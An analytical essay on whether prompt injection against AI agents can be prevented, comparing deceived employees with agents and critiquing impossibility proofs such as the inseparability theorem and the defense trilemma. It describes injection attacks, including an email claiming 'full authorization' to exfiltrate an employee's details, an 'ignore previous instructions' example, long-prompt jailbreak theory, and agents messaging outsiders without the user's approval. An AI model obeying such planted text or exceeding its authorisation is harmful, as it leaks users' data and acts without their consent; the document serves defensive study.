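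Some of the failures they found did not involve a pair. In 100 email threads, a colleague asked an agent to do one task the user had authorised and to send an outsider a message the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. After the user added one sentence requiring their approval for messages to outsiders, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. The agents had therefore mainly lacked a clear instruction, and no attacker had hidden the truth from them.

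The corollary also doesn't follow from the argument that each method of verification covers only some contexts, because a company can combine several methods and decide which actions an agent may take on unverified evidence. If the refund assistant pays only claims that the department head has approved in a secure record, no wording in an email can make an unapproved claim look approved. The department head might still approve a claim because of a fake receipt. Whether paying it counts as a mistake depends on whether the company's rule is to pay approved claims or true ones.

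The prediction is more convincing for agents that depend on new information from unfamiliar sources. Park and colleagues note that restricting a security agent to well-established sources is reasonable for old flaws but defeats the purpose for new ones, which may be covered by only a single article. Comparing several sources helped their agents only when a correct one existed. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026), which tries to certify an agent's actions using multiple sources, lists scarce corroboration among its limitations.

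## Deceived employees as evidence about authority hierarchies

A human clerk who cannot check an approval faces the same trade-off as an agent. Employees know whom they answer to, and employers train them to recognise deception, yet strangers still trick them into handing over passwords and money. An instruction hierarchy gives a model a similar ranking of who may direct it, so it may fail in the same way.

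Employees can know who is in charge and still be deceived, so learning who is in charge does not by itself make a learner immune to deception. The stronger conclusion, that no learner could ever be immune, would follow only if every possible learner shared whatever makes people fail, so it depends on why people fail.

### False superiors and false facts

A stranger can deceive an employee by posing as someone entitled to give orders, or by supplying false information that the employee uses while following genuine orders.

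The best-known experiment on false superiors took place in real hospital wards. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues had an unknown "Dr Smith" telephone 22 nurses, one at a time, and tell each to give a patient 20 milligrams of an unfamiliar drug. The label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose. The caller said he was in a hurry and would sign the paperwork later. Hospital rules forbade telephone orders, and the drug was not on the ward's approved list. Twenty-one of the nurses set out to give the drug, actually a harmless sugar pill, before the researchers stopped them.

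Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* reports that about half of the nurses who complied had noticed the overdose but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. The others never noticed it. The science publisher JoVE notes that nurses whom the researchers only asked about such a call did not expect to obey.

In 1977 Rank and Jacobson ran a similar experiment with a familiar drug and the name of a doctor the nurses knew, and let the nurses consult colleagues. Only 2 of 18 obeyed. Several conditions changed at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. But nurses with much the same place in the hierarchy nearly always obeyed in the first experiment and nearly always refused in the second, which suggests that their circumstances mattered a great deal.

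A cruder deception worked in the 1990s and 2000s, when a man telephoned fast-food restaurants, claimed to be a police officer and persuaded managers to strip-search their employees. Schneier and Raghavan (2026) describe the case in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, an essay for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum.

False facts are more typical of business email compromise, in which a criminal impersonates a colleague, supplier or adviser, often to redirect a payment. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes an elderly home buyer in Missouri who received an email that seemed to come from the company handling the purchase. It gave instructions for wiring more than $1.3 million to an account that was not the company's.

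One way to tell the two kinds of deception apart is to ask whether the victim's action would have been allowed if the stranger's story had been true.

| Victim | What the stranger supplied | Allowed if the story were true? |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse who prepares a double dose | An order from a supposed doctor | No |
| Manager who strip-searches an employee | An order from a supposed police officer | No |
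| Clerk who pays an invoice on the "chief executive's" orders | An order from a supposed superior | Depends on the firm's rules |
| Home buyer who wires money to the wrong account | A false fact about where to send it | Yes |
| Employee who opens a fake notice about holidays | A false fact about who sent it | Yes |

The nurses broke rules that applied even to orders from real doctors. In the terms used for models, they violated precedence by putting an order above those rules. A nurse who refused every telephone order would have resisted the caller without having to identify him, but she would also have refused real doctors in emergencies.

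The home buyer broke no rule. The buyer was right to send the money, and only the account number was wrong, so this was a failure of outcome correctness. Understanding better who was in charge would not have helped. If forged payment instructions look the same as genuine ones to the person reading them, that person cannot accept every genuine one and reject every forgery without some further check.

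A forged order from the chief executive may fall between these cases. If the firm lets its chief executive order payments by email, a clerk who obeys the forgery stays within the permitted actions but lacks instruction integrity, because the command came from someone with no right to give it. This kind of forgery is getting easier. The FBI has warned that AI can imitate an executive's emails or voice to order a payment, according to CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026).

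### What training does for employees

Hofling's experiment was small and is now 60 years old. Researchers have since run much larger trials on phishing, the use of deceptive emails to get people to open a harmful link or attachment or reveal a password.

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, worked with a company that sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees over 15 months. Employees clicked on only 5.67% of the emails. But 32.1% of employees clicked at least once, and 25.4% of employees did something dangerous, such as entering their password.

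When half of the employees fell for an email, they saw a web page that explained the mistake and offered advice, a video and quizzes. This group did worse afterwards, clicking 3,593 times in total, compared with 3,087 for the group that never saw the page. Lain and colleagues suggest that the training may have given people a false sense that the company's IT department was protecting them. They caution that their result applies only to this way of delivering voluntary training.

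Warnings worked much better. A short notice above the email saying it looked suspicious cut clicks by about 64%, and a longer notice listing the reasons did not cut them significantly more. However, the company had sent the fake emails itself, so it could put a notice on every one, whereas a real filter can only warn about the emails it flags.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), ran a similar trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. Each month for eight months, employees received one of ten fake emails. Those who clicked saw only an error page if they were in the control group, while those in the other four groups saw different kinds of training. The trained groups' average failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's.

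The choice of email mattered far more. A notice about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of its recipients, while one about a change in holiday policy fooled 30.8%. In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked. By the eighth, 56% had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided all seven earlier emails.

More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later. They may have been more careful to begin with, but those who completed a non-interactive lesson showed no such improvement. This is some evidence that the interactive lessons taught them something. Ho and colleagues also found no link between how recently employees had taken their compulsory annual security course and how often they clicked.

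A follow-up by Lain and colleagues, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found small benefits from training. But as Ho and colleagues point out, an email warning employees of the consequences of failing again worked just as well, so the benefit may come mostly from reminding people that phishing exists.

Better training design could still improve these results. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 fake phishing campaigns that a university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not. Much of that gap reflected lasting differences between people. The rest largely disappeared when the training page explained how phishing plays on emotions and mental shortcuts, or urged people to report suspicious emails. Everyone who clicked saw a training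 page, so the data cannot show how they would have behaved without one.

The trials are better evidence about how well employees spot lies than about how readily they obey authority. Most of the emails posed as routine notices, and an employee who opened a genuine notice would have done nothing wrong. Lain and colleagues had planned a ninth email impersonating the chief executive, which would have tested more directly how employees respond to a false superior, but the company cancelled it because it caused so much confusion among staff.

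### Losses to fraud

In 2025 the FBI received 24,768 complaints about business email compromise, with reported losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. Losses were $2.77 billion in 2024 and $2.95 billion in 2023. Only investment fraud cost victims more in 2025. The news site CyberScoop reports that most of the money went by wire transfer.

These figures leave out attempts that employees rejected, so we cannot calculate from them how often the fraud works. They also combine forged orders with false bank details, and businesses with private individuals. Still, they show that the fraud remains profitable after years of warnings, even though its victims have strong financial reasons to avoid it.

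### OpenAI's customer-service worker

OpenAI's March 2026 post on resisting prompt injection uses the comparison with employees as a guide to building agents. OpenAI describes a worker who can issue refunds and gift cards for an employer, while customers may lie about a missing refund or make threats to get one. The employer gives the worker rules but expects some customers to mislead the worker anyway, so it uses software to cap refunds and flag likely phishing emails. OpenAI wants designers to treat agents the same way, so that manipulation does limited damage when it succeeds.

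The post includes an attack that outside researchers reported in 2025. An email about a company restructuring asked the reader to find an employee's name and address in another message. It said the reader's assistant had "full authorization" to process such details and should submit them to what it called a compliance system. In the researchers' test, the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might have information about a new employee process. The attack worked 50% of the time.

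That figure describes one email paired with one very broad request, so it is not a general success rate. It would still be alarming in practice. If each email independently had a 50% chance of working, an attacker who sent five would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

The attack combines a false statement with a false claim of authority, as many frauds against employees do. OpenAI writes that software that screens incoming text usually misses such attacks, because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie and the software often lacks the necessary context. One of the company's safeguards, Safe Url, checks whether the assistant is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. If so, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission.

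OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering (manipulating people into unsafe actions) better than a human could, though it adds that using such a model will not always be feasible or affordable. The comparison with employees therefore supports building safeguards around today's agents, but OpenAI does not use it to argue that models must always be as easy to fool as people.

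### Objections to the comparison

The technology news site The Decoder rejected an earlier version of this comparison, which OpenAI made in a December 2025 post. The Decoder's article *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* argues that scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, trust and time pressure, while prompt injection exploits an architectural flaw in language models, which cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's. It says users can learn to avoid scams, but it is up to OpenAI to fix the model. By equating the two, the article argues, OpenAI shifts responsibility onto users or suggests that it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do.

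The objection fits some attacks better than others. It is hard to imagine haste or misplaced trust leading a human assistant to send the resignation letter in OpenAI's December example. But a forged approval could fool even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly.

Training achieved little in the field trials, which also weakens The Decoder's point about educating users. In its March post, OpenAI asks designers to provide safeguards that hold when the agent fails, which puts much of the responsibility on the people who build it.

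Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan explain in more detail what people have that models lack. In their essay, a customer at a drive-through restaurant orders a cheeseburger, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. Almost no worker would do it. Schneier and Raghavan attribute this to three layers of defence. People are instinctively more careful when a loss would be large or irreversible. They learn from dealing with others and remember who has cheated them. Their employers teach them procedures, including when to ask for approval or call a manager.

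People weigh these layers against each other and tend to stop and reconsider when something feels wrong, which Schneier and Raghavan call an "interruption reflex". In their view, a model turns all this context into similarities between pieces of text. It may correctly say that a restaurant worker should not give away the cash, but it does not detect whether it is working at a restaurant or answering a hypothetical question. Its training also encourages it to please the user and to answer when it should say it doesn't know, and prepares it better for average cases than for rare ones. They conclude that current models are "far more gullible than people".

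Schneier and Raghavan acknowledge that training or engineering could change some of this, calling the overconfidence a training choice and the missing reflex an engineering deficiency. There are already signs of change. The Decoder reports that after OpenAI's December update, the agent noticed the instruction to resign and asked the user how to proceed. This was only one attack, and OpenAI already knew about it, but the agent paused in the way the essay describes. The reflex is unreliable in people too, since many of Hofling's nurses noticed the overdose and carried on.

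Schneier and Raghavan are inconsistent about whether immunity is possible. They call prompt injection "an unsolvable problem", but also write that they "honestly don't know" whether a model could be immune while taking trusted commands and untrusted text through the same channel. Their evidence is about current models, so it supports the more cautious statement.

### How far the evidence about people reaches

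The human studies support the conclusion that people can know a hierarchy well, receive training against deception and still obey an impostor, but not that a language model must do the same. Most people make mistakes in long multiplication after years of school, but that doesn't mean a calculator must make them too.

Models also differ from employees in that an attacker with access to the same model can test emails in private until one works, then send it to a target that has had no warning. Copies of one model have the same weaknesses, so an email that deceives one firm's assistant may deceive those of many other firms if they use the same model with similar instructions. The best emails from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's automated attacker often worked on models made by other companies too.

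Fraudsters who target people can also make many attempts. At the average click rate in Lain and colleagues' trial, an email sent to 50 employees would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one click, if the employees reacted independently. But each attempt may also alert the company. Employees in that trial used a button in their email program to report 11,035 of the fake emails, fast enough for the company to detect a new campaign within minutes. People differ in how easily they are fooled, so colleagues can catch what one person misses. Copies of a model provide less of this protection because they tend to miss the same things.

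Other differences favour the model, which does not get tired or bored. Hydari and colleagues cite research in which multitasking and a heavy load on working memory severely impaired people's ability to detect phishing. Models may have a comparable problem, since Schneier and Raghavan write that they misfire when the context is overwhelming and complex. But a developer can test for this and shorten the model's input.

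Developers can also retrain a model far more thoroughly than an employer can retrain its staff, because employees can close a training page after a few seconds and a model can't skip its training. Developers can then release the improved version to every customer at once. Retraining like that which OpenAI gives its browser agent could reduce failures by much more than the 1.7 points at UC San Diego Health, although a model that resists known attacks may still fail against new ones.

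Researchers can also give a model the same email a thousand times, change one clause and measure what happens inside it, whereas Hofling could surprise each nurse only once. A model with fixed parameters is a mathematical object, so the statement "this model never outputs a payment above £500, whatever the email says" is precise enough to prove or refute. No one can describe a nurse as exactly, so human failures cannot settle whether a proof about a model is possible.

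### Where firms get their assurances

When a mistaken payment would be unacceptable, firms can use procedures that still work after a clerk has believed a lie, so they do not have to prove that the clerk cannot be fooled.

One such procedure is the callback, in which an employee confirms a request by phoning a number the firm already has on file, because a number in the email might belong to the fraudster. Banks can make similar checks. In April 2025, a city government office in Oregon fell for a fraudulent email and wired more than $6 million to the same account that had received the Missouri home buyer's money. The receiving bank, which had already frozen that account, contacted the city's bank to confirm the wire instructions. They turned out to be false, and the city's bank recalled the money.

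Requiring two signatures helps if the second person makes an independent check. Suppose each of two clerks approves one forged invoice in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one forgery in a hundred gets past both. If the second clerk reads the same email and trusts the first clerk's signature, the rate stays close to one in ten. A second copy of a model is a poor check on the first, because an email that fools one will often fool the other.

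Payment limits give a firmer assurance because they do not depend on anyone spotting a lie. If the bank refuses any single payment above £500, a completely deceived clerk cannot send £5,000 in one payment, though the clerk can still pay a fraudster £400. The limit takes precedence over the fraudster's instructions for each individual payment, and the firm does not need to know how the clerk thinks to be sure of this.

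A procedure provides this kind of assurance only if the person who might be deceived cannot skip it. Hofling's hospital had a rule against telephone orders, but the nurses could break it because they had access to the drug. If a pharmacist had kept the drug and released it only for a signed order, the caller would have had to deceive the pharmacist too. Similarly, a deceived agent can ignore a limit written into its instructions unless payment software enforces that limit, as the pharmacist would have enforced the hospital's rule.

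Such restrictions have drawbacks. Schneier and Raghavan argue that an agent can be at most two of fast, smart and secure. For a drive-through, they would choose fast and secure, training the agent narrowly on food orders and having it pass everything else to a manager. Similarly, a firm that phones every supplier before paying will pay some of them late.

Recovering money after a fraud is less certain than preventing the payment. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team tried to stop transfers in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million of it, or 58%. Some of an agent's mistakes, such as emailing a confidential file to a stranger, cannot be undone at all, so any check on disclosures has to happen before the agent sends anything.

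## Arguments from shared representations and finite training

In June 2026, Pant and colleagues published what they call the inseparability theorem, which is based on the mathematics of language models. They conclude that nobody can perfectly prevent prompt injection in a model that processes instructions and data in the same way and has nothing built in to keep them apart. Parts of their argument are sound, but the proof doesn't establish that conclusion.

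A transformer first replaces each token in its input with a list of numbers called an embedding. The token "pay" has the same embedding whether the developer or a stranger wrote it.

### Meaning and encoding

Pant and colleagues call their target property semantic-faithful control. It covers decisions such as whether to refuse, whether to use a tool and whether to write something to memory, which may depend on what untrusted text means but not on how its writer encoded it. If C(s, u) is the set of probabilities of these decisions, given trusted instructions s and untrusted text u, the property requires

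C(s, u) = C(s, u′) whenever u and u′ mean the same thing.

A refund assistant with this property would treat a claim the same way whether it was written in plain English, encoded in base64 (a code that turns any text into letters, digits and symbols), or followed by gibberish. Real models have failed this kind of test. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues found meaningless strings that, when added to harmful requests, made several models comply instead of refusing.

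An assistant can have semantic-faithful control without resisting prompt injection, for example if it pays £5,000 whenever an email demands it, in any language or code. A second assistant might pay approved claims written in English but reject anything in base64. It lacks semantic-faithful control, although rejecting base64 probably makes it safer. Pant and colleagues call the property a minimum requirement for a secure agent, and their argument relies on this claim to get from "no model can guarantee the property" to "no model can prevent prompt injection". The second example suggests that the claim is false.

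### Recovering a text's source

The first part of the theorem concerns how well anyone could work out where a text came from using only the model's internal numbers. Suppose that a representation Z is equally likely to come from trusted or untrusted text. Even the best possible guess about its source is wrong with probability

½(1 − TV),

where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of Z. To calculate it, take the difference between the two probabilities of each possible value, ignore the minus signs, add up the differences and halve the total. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no value can come from both sources.

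Suppose that only three tokens exist, with these frequencies:

| Token | In trusted text | In untrusted text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| must | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| the | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| thanks | 10% | 40% | 30% |

The differences add up to 60%, so TV is 0.3 and the best guess is wrong 35% of the time. The best strategy is to guess "trusted" after seeing "must" and "untrusted" after seeing "thanks". Seeing "the" doesn't help.

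Pant and colleagues compared real system prompts from four public collections with 50,000 user messages, using the tokenizers of three different models. Between 61.5% and 82.3% of the distinct tokens in the system prompts also appeared in the user messages. They also measured the overlap with each token weighted by how often it occurred. This overlap, which equals 1 minus the total variation distance (TV), was between 0.517 and 0.547, so the best guess about whether a single token came from a system prompt or a user message would be wrong 26% or 27% of the time.

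A model can usually base its guess on more than one token, though. If the tokens in the three-word example were independent, a guess based on 50 of them would be wrong less than 1% of the time. An attacker can make guessing harder by choosing words that resemble an instruction, and Pant and colleagues extend their formula to whole texts written by such an attacker. A transformer also has information about each token's position and about the special tokens that mark the start of a message. Pant and colleagues reply that a token's position doesn't show who wrote it, and that attackers can type the markers too.

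This part of the theorem is only loosely related to the target property, which compares two *untrusted* texts with the same meaning. A model could identify both texts as untrusted and still treat them differently because it failed to recognise that they mean the same thing.

### How untrusted text reaches a decision

The second part concerns attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions in its input. At the position where the model chooses its next action, attention produces a weighted sum:

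h = Σ αⱼvⱼ (over trusted positions) + Σ αⱼvⱼ (over untrusted positions).

Here vⱼ is the contribution from position j and αⱼ is its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. If an email's tokens have a combined weight of 0.3, the email contributes to the numbers the model uses to decide whether to pay. If untrusted text had zero weight wherever the model makes decisions, the model could not use the email to decide anything.

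This argument repeats the argument from usefulness and adds a mechanism. It shows how an email can influence a decision, but not that the email affects the decision improperly. Later layers might use information from the email to word a reply but not to choose a tool.

### Finite training and endless rewordings

The third part starts from the many ways an attacker can express the same claim, such as paraphrasing it, translating it, replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets or adding gibberish. Training can include only a finite number of these versions, so it always leaves out some version, u\*. Correct behaviour on the training examples does not by itself guarantee correct behaviour on u\*.

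Pant and colleagues combine the three parts of their argument. Untrusted text affects the model's decisions, and the model cannot perfectly identify its source, so any defence inside the model has to rely on what the model has learned. Training cannot cover every version of a text, so they conclude that no such defence can guarantee semantic-faithful control.

The proof ends with the conclusion that the required equation "fails" for u\* and a training text with the same meaning, on the grounds that the defence cannot guarantee the same decision for both. This doesn't follow, because a model can treat u\* correctly even if no training example forced it to.

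For example, suppose a program computes ax + by and has to learn a and b from examples of addition. The examples 1 + 2 = 3 and 2 + 1 = 3 are enough to show that a and b must both be 1. With those values, the program will add every pair of numbers correctly, including infinitely many it never saw. We can prove this because we know the program computes ax + by. Two correct answers alone would not guarantee it.

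The weaker conclusion, that no defence inside the model can guarantee the property, has a similar gap. The argument rules out a guarantee based only on correct answers to training examples. A proof could instead start from the finished model's parameters, which its developer knows exactly. This might be impractically hard for a model with billions of parameters, but the theorem does not show that it is impossible. A model with a limited input length has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle someone could even check them all.

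The three premises also allow for an assistant that uses emails to write summaries but chooses tools based only on the developer's instructions. Emails would enter its internal calculations, and it would have learned from finitely many examples, yet no rewording of an email would change its choice of tool.

A separate result in the same paper excludes this assistant, but only under two further assumptions, which rule out networks that cancel or ignore changes in the internal numbers that feed into a decision. Under these assumptions, a meaningless change to a text that alters those numbers almost always alters the probabilities of the decision too. However, "almost always" refers to changes that can vary continuously, and an attacker can only swap, add or remove tokens.

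The change in probability may also be very small. If semantic-faithful control forbids even the tiny differences that follow from Nikolaou and colleagues' work, probably no ordinary transformer has it, but differences that small would hardly help an attacker.

### Do the two kinds of text overlap inside the model?

The formula for identifying a text's source implies that some error is unavoidable only if trusted and untrusted text can produce the same representation. This is certain in the embeddings because the two kinds of text share words. But the model makes its decisions in later layers, after combining each token with its context, and Pant and colleagues assume that the representations overlap there too.

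They tried to support this assumption by measuring Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. They ran 300 system prompts and 300 user messages through it, averaged its internal numbers for each text, and compared the two groups using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD measures how much the averages of smooth functions can differ between the groups, and it is zero if the two distributions are identical. It was 0.61 at the input, rose to 0.91 at layer 8 and fell to 0.76 at layer 31. They took this as evidence that the model partly separates the two kinds of text in its middle layers but substantial overlap remains throughout.

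The measurement suggests some separation, but it cannot establish overlap. If trusted text always produced an even number between 1 and 1,000, and untrusted text always produced an odd one, the two would never overlap, so TV would be 1 and anyone could identify the source from the number. But even and odd numbers alternate so closely that any smooth function has almost the same average over both, so the MMD would be close to zero. *Hilbert space embeddings and metrics on probability measures* (2009) contains a general proof that different distributions can have an arbitrarily small MMD.

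A larger MMD doesn't settle the question either. Under one common way of scaling the statistic, two tight, widely separated clusters score about 0.89, close to the highest value in Llama. System prompts and user messages also differ in topic and style, so a model might represent them differently without tracking who wrote them.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, tested for separation more directly by training simple classifiers to tell instructions from data using the internal numbers of Llama 3.1 8B. They used prompts designed so that individual words would not reveal the answer. After several layers, even an ordinary version of the model represented the two differently enough for the classifiers to separate them reliably.

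The overlap assumption is plausible for deceptive attacks on current models. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models internally represent text that imitates a trusted role much like text that really has that role. But this finding covers only the models tested, and sharing embeddings does not force every possible model to behave the same way.

### Attacks in practice

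Pant and colleagues also tested whether attacks changed what Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B did. Each prompt combined strict rules for a financial service, an ordinary question about investments, and one of five known attacks, such as a fake message from an administrator. Both models refused all five attacks.

The attacks changed the length and wording of the replies. Pant and colleagues acknowledge that this does not strictly violate their property, because the models still refused. Even a different decision would not clearly have violated it, since a fake administrator's message adds meaning to the prompt. Ten refusals are far too few to show that the models are safe, but they are not evidence that the models must fail.

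Pant and colleagues also cite a technique that makes a model much less likely to refuse by editing its parameters. This suggests that refusal depends on the same internal numbers as the rest of the model's behaviour. But a stranger who can only send emails cannot edit the parameters.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers only models that rely on training alone to separate instructions from data. Pant and colleagues exempt models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate networks, models that block attention from untrusted text to the positions where decisions form, and systems in which outside software authorises each tool call. They also exempt the design in *ASIDE*, which gives instructions and data separate embeddings, although injected instructions sometimes succeeded against it. Exempt designs may still be vulnerable, but this argument gives no reason to think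 they must be.

The theorem also has no bearing on false facts or forged approvals. "The department head has approved this" and "The department head has not approved this" differ in meaning, so the property allows the assistant to pay one claim and refuse the other. An assistant that believed the first sentence in every language and every code could satisfy the property and still pay every claim that came with a forged approval. The property also allows a shopping agent to give in to a misleading argument, as long as it gives in just as readily when someone rewords the argument.

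### The comparison with computer memory

Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection to an older weakness in computers. Most computers store a program's instructions and its data in the same memory. In a buffer overflow attack, an attacker sends a program more input than it has reserved memory for. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory and can make the processor run the attacker's data as instructions.

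Engineers took about three decades to bring such attacks under control. They made programs check the length of their input, placed values in memory that would reveal an overwrite, and randomised the memory locations that programs used. From 2003, processors could prevent anything stored in an area reserved for data from running. Languages such as Rust and Java prevent this kind of error altogether. Pant and colleagues expect prompt injection to require a similar combination of defences, including separate channels for instructions and data inside the model. They use the comparison only as an explanation, not in the proof.

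The comparison has the same weakness that David C found in the comparison with SQL injection. A processor handles instructions and data differently, so hardware can detect when it is about to run something stored as data. A language model has no equivalent point at which to make this check, so even a perfect label marking text as data would not prevent the model from following instructions in it.

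The history of buffer overflows is also some evidence against an impossibility result. Programs written in Rust and Java run on the same shared memory as the vulnerable ones, so sharing memory did not make protection impossible. But when processors began blocking data from running as code, attackers learned to take control by chaining together pieces of code already in the program, without supplying any instructions of their own. A forged approval works similarly on the refund assistant, because it exploits the developer's genuine instruction to pay approved claims.

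### An earlier theorem about long prompts

An argument against precedence has to identify a text that leads to a forbidden output, and *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to doing so than the inseparability theorem does. It proves that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring out any bad behaviour that has a nonzero probability. The paper is mainly about users who try to get around a model's safety training, but the same reasoning could apply to a stranger's email.

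They treat the model's distribution over texts, P, as a mixture of a bad part and a good part:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

The bad part, P₋, has weight α before anyone prompts the model. Each sentence typical of the bad part makes the model more likely to continue as the bad part would. The number β is a minimum for how strongly such a sentence points to the bad part on average, and ε is how close the model's behaviour has to come to the bad part's level. A prompt of

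(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences is then enough. If β is 5, ε is 0.1 and the bad part has a weight of one in 100 million, five sentences will do. If its weight is only one in 10 trillion, seven will do. Safety training that makes bad behaviour much rarer may therefore give little protection against a deliberate attack. Under some further assumptions, putting the developer's instructions before the attack makes the required prompt longer but does not prevent the attack.

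But the proof requires more than a nonzero probability of bad behavior. The bad part of the model must remain distinguishable from the good part as the text grows, and it must keep behaving badly after every possible prompt. For example, a model might ignore its prompt and choose each sentence independently at random, with a 1% chance of choosing a rude one. No prompt can make this model ruder, and the theorem doesn't apply to it because no part of it is consistently rude.

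Wolf and colleagues could not extract the bad part of a real model, so they trained a copy of Llama 2 13B to behave badly as a substitute. In one test, they gave sentences from the disagreeable copy to the ordinary safety-trained model, which became disagreeable itself after about three sentences. An instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. The experiment fits the theory, but it cannot confirm that the original model contained the kind of bad part the proof requires.

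Later researchers reached similar conclusions from different assumptions. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, noted that earlier theory had treated language models as generating single sentences. They modelled longer replies and let the attacker change a request's wording but not its subject. They still proved that safety training could not prevent every attack, but they assumed that this training left harmful replies among the model's possible outputs.

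*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) found some support for that picture by comparing Llama 3.1 8B before and after safety training. The training made harmful behaviour less likely at the start, but did not make it harder for examples in the prompt to bring it back. Among toy models, larger ones needed more training to suppress an unwanted behaviour.

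These findings make it more likely that some email could cause a current model to produce an output its developer does not permit. They do not show that training must leave the harmful behaviour in place for an email to trigger.

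## Arguments that input filters must fail

The inseparability theorem covers only defences that training puts inside a model, so a company might instead put a filter in front of the model. The filter reads each email, then blocks it, rewrites it or lets it through. If the filter stopped every email that leads to a forbidden output, the refund assistant would have precedence even if the model behind it followed instructions from anyone. Researchers have proved several limits on such filters, but the proofs cover fewer cases than some summaries suggest.

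### The defense trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, studied filters that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. They give each prompt x a danger score f(x), which measures how badly the model behaves in response. Prompts that score below a threshold τ are safe, and those above it are unsafe. The filter turns x into D(x), and ideally it would have three properties:

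- Continuity: similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- Utility preservation: D(x) = x for every safe prompt.
- Completeness: f(D(x)) < τ for every prompt.

Bhatt and colleagues proved that no filter has all three. They assumed that the score is also continuous, that some prompts are safe and others unsafe, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning it is all in one piece.

Suppose that each prompt is a number from 0 to 1, its danger score is the number itself, and the threshold is 0.5. The filter D has to leave 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on unchanged because they are safe. These numbers approach 0.5 and D is continuous, so their rewrites must approach D(0.5). But the rewrites are the same numbers, so D(0.5) = 0.5. The filter therefore lets 0.5 through unchanged, even though 0.5 is not below the threshold.

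The general proof has five steps:

1. The set of prompts that the filter leaves unchanged is closed, which means that it includes every prompt on its own edge. This follows from continuity.
2. That set contains all the safe prompts, so it also contains every prompt on the edge of the safe region.
3. The safe region is open, which means that any prompt close enough to a safe one is also safe. This follows from the continuity of the score.
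4. In a connected space, only the empty set and the whole space are both open and closed. The safe region is neither of these, so it is not closed, and some prompt z lies on its edge but outside it.
5. The score of z cannot be above τ, because safe prompts with scores below τ come arbitrarily close to it. It cannot be below τ either, because z would then be safe. So f(z) = τ, and by step 2 the filter leaves z unchanged.

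A filter can have any two of the three properties: continuity, utility preservation and completeness. If it turns every number from 0.5 upwards into 0, it preserves utility and is complete, but it is discontinuous at 0.5. If it replaces every prompt with the same safe one, it is continuous and complete but useless. If it does nothing, it is continuous and preserves utility but is not complete.

Bhatt and colleagues checked the theory's roughly 360 theorems in Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof. The mathematics is therefore correct, but Lean cannot check whether the assumptions describe real filters.

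### How bad is the guaranteed failure?

The prompt that gets through scores exactly τ. In the example with numbers, a filter could leave numbers up to 0.5 unchanged and replace larger numbers with 0.5. This filter is continuous, and none of its outputs score above the threshold. It is incomplete only because a score of exactly 0.5 doesn't count as safe. Bhatt and colleagues accept that if the model's behaviour at the threshold is benign, their theorem is "true but harmless".

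The owner could also give up a little usefulness. A filter that turns every prompt scoring above 0.49 into one scoring 0.49 is continuous and complete, and it changes only the safe prompts that score between 0.49 and 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for such compromises. If the filter may change a safe prompt's score by up to ε, some prompt still comes out with a score of at least τ − ε. In this example τ is 0.5 and ε is 0.01, so that minimum is 0.49, which is safe.

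To show that some prompts stay strictly unsafe, they need a further condition about steepness. Let K be the most by which the filter can multiply the distance between two prompts, and let ℓ be the most by which it changes the danger score per unit of distance that it moves a prompt. A prompt x stays unsafe after filtering if

f(x) > τ + ℓ(K + 1) × (distance from x to z).

This means that danger rises faster from z to x than the filter can reduce it. The filter that turns everything above 0.5 into 0.5 has ℓ = 1 and K = 1, so no prompt can meet the condition, because the amount by which x exceeds 0.5 would have to be more than twice itself.

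Whether the condition holds depends on the filter as well as the model. A filter that moves prompts in the direction that reduces danger fastest can avoid meeting it altogether, so the result does not show that every continuous filter leaves some prompts strictly unsafe.

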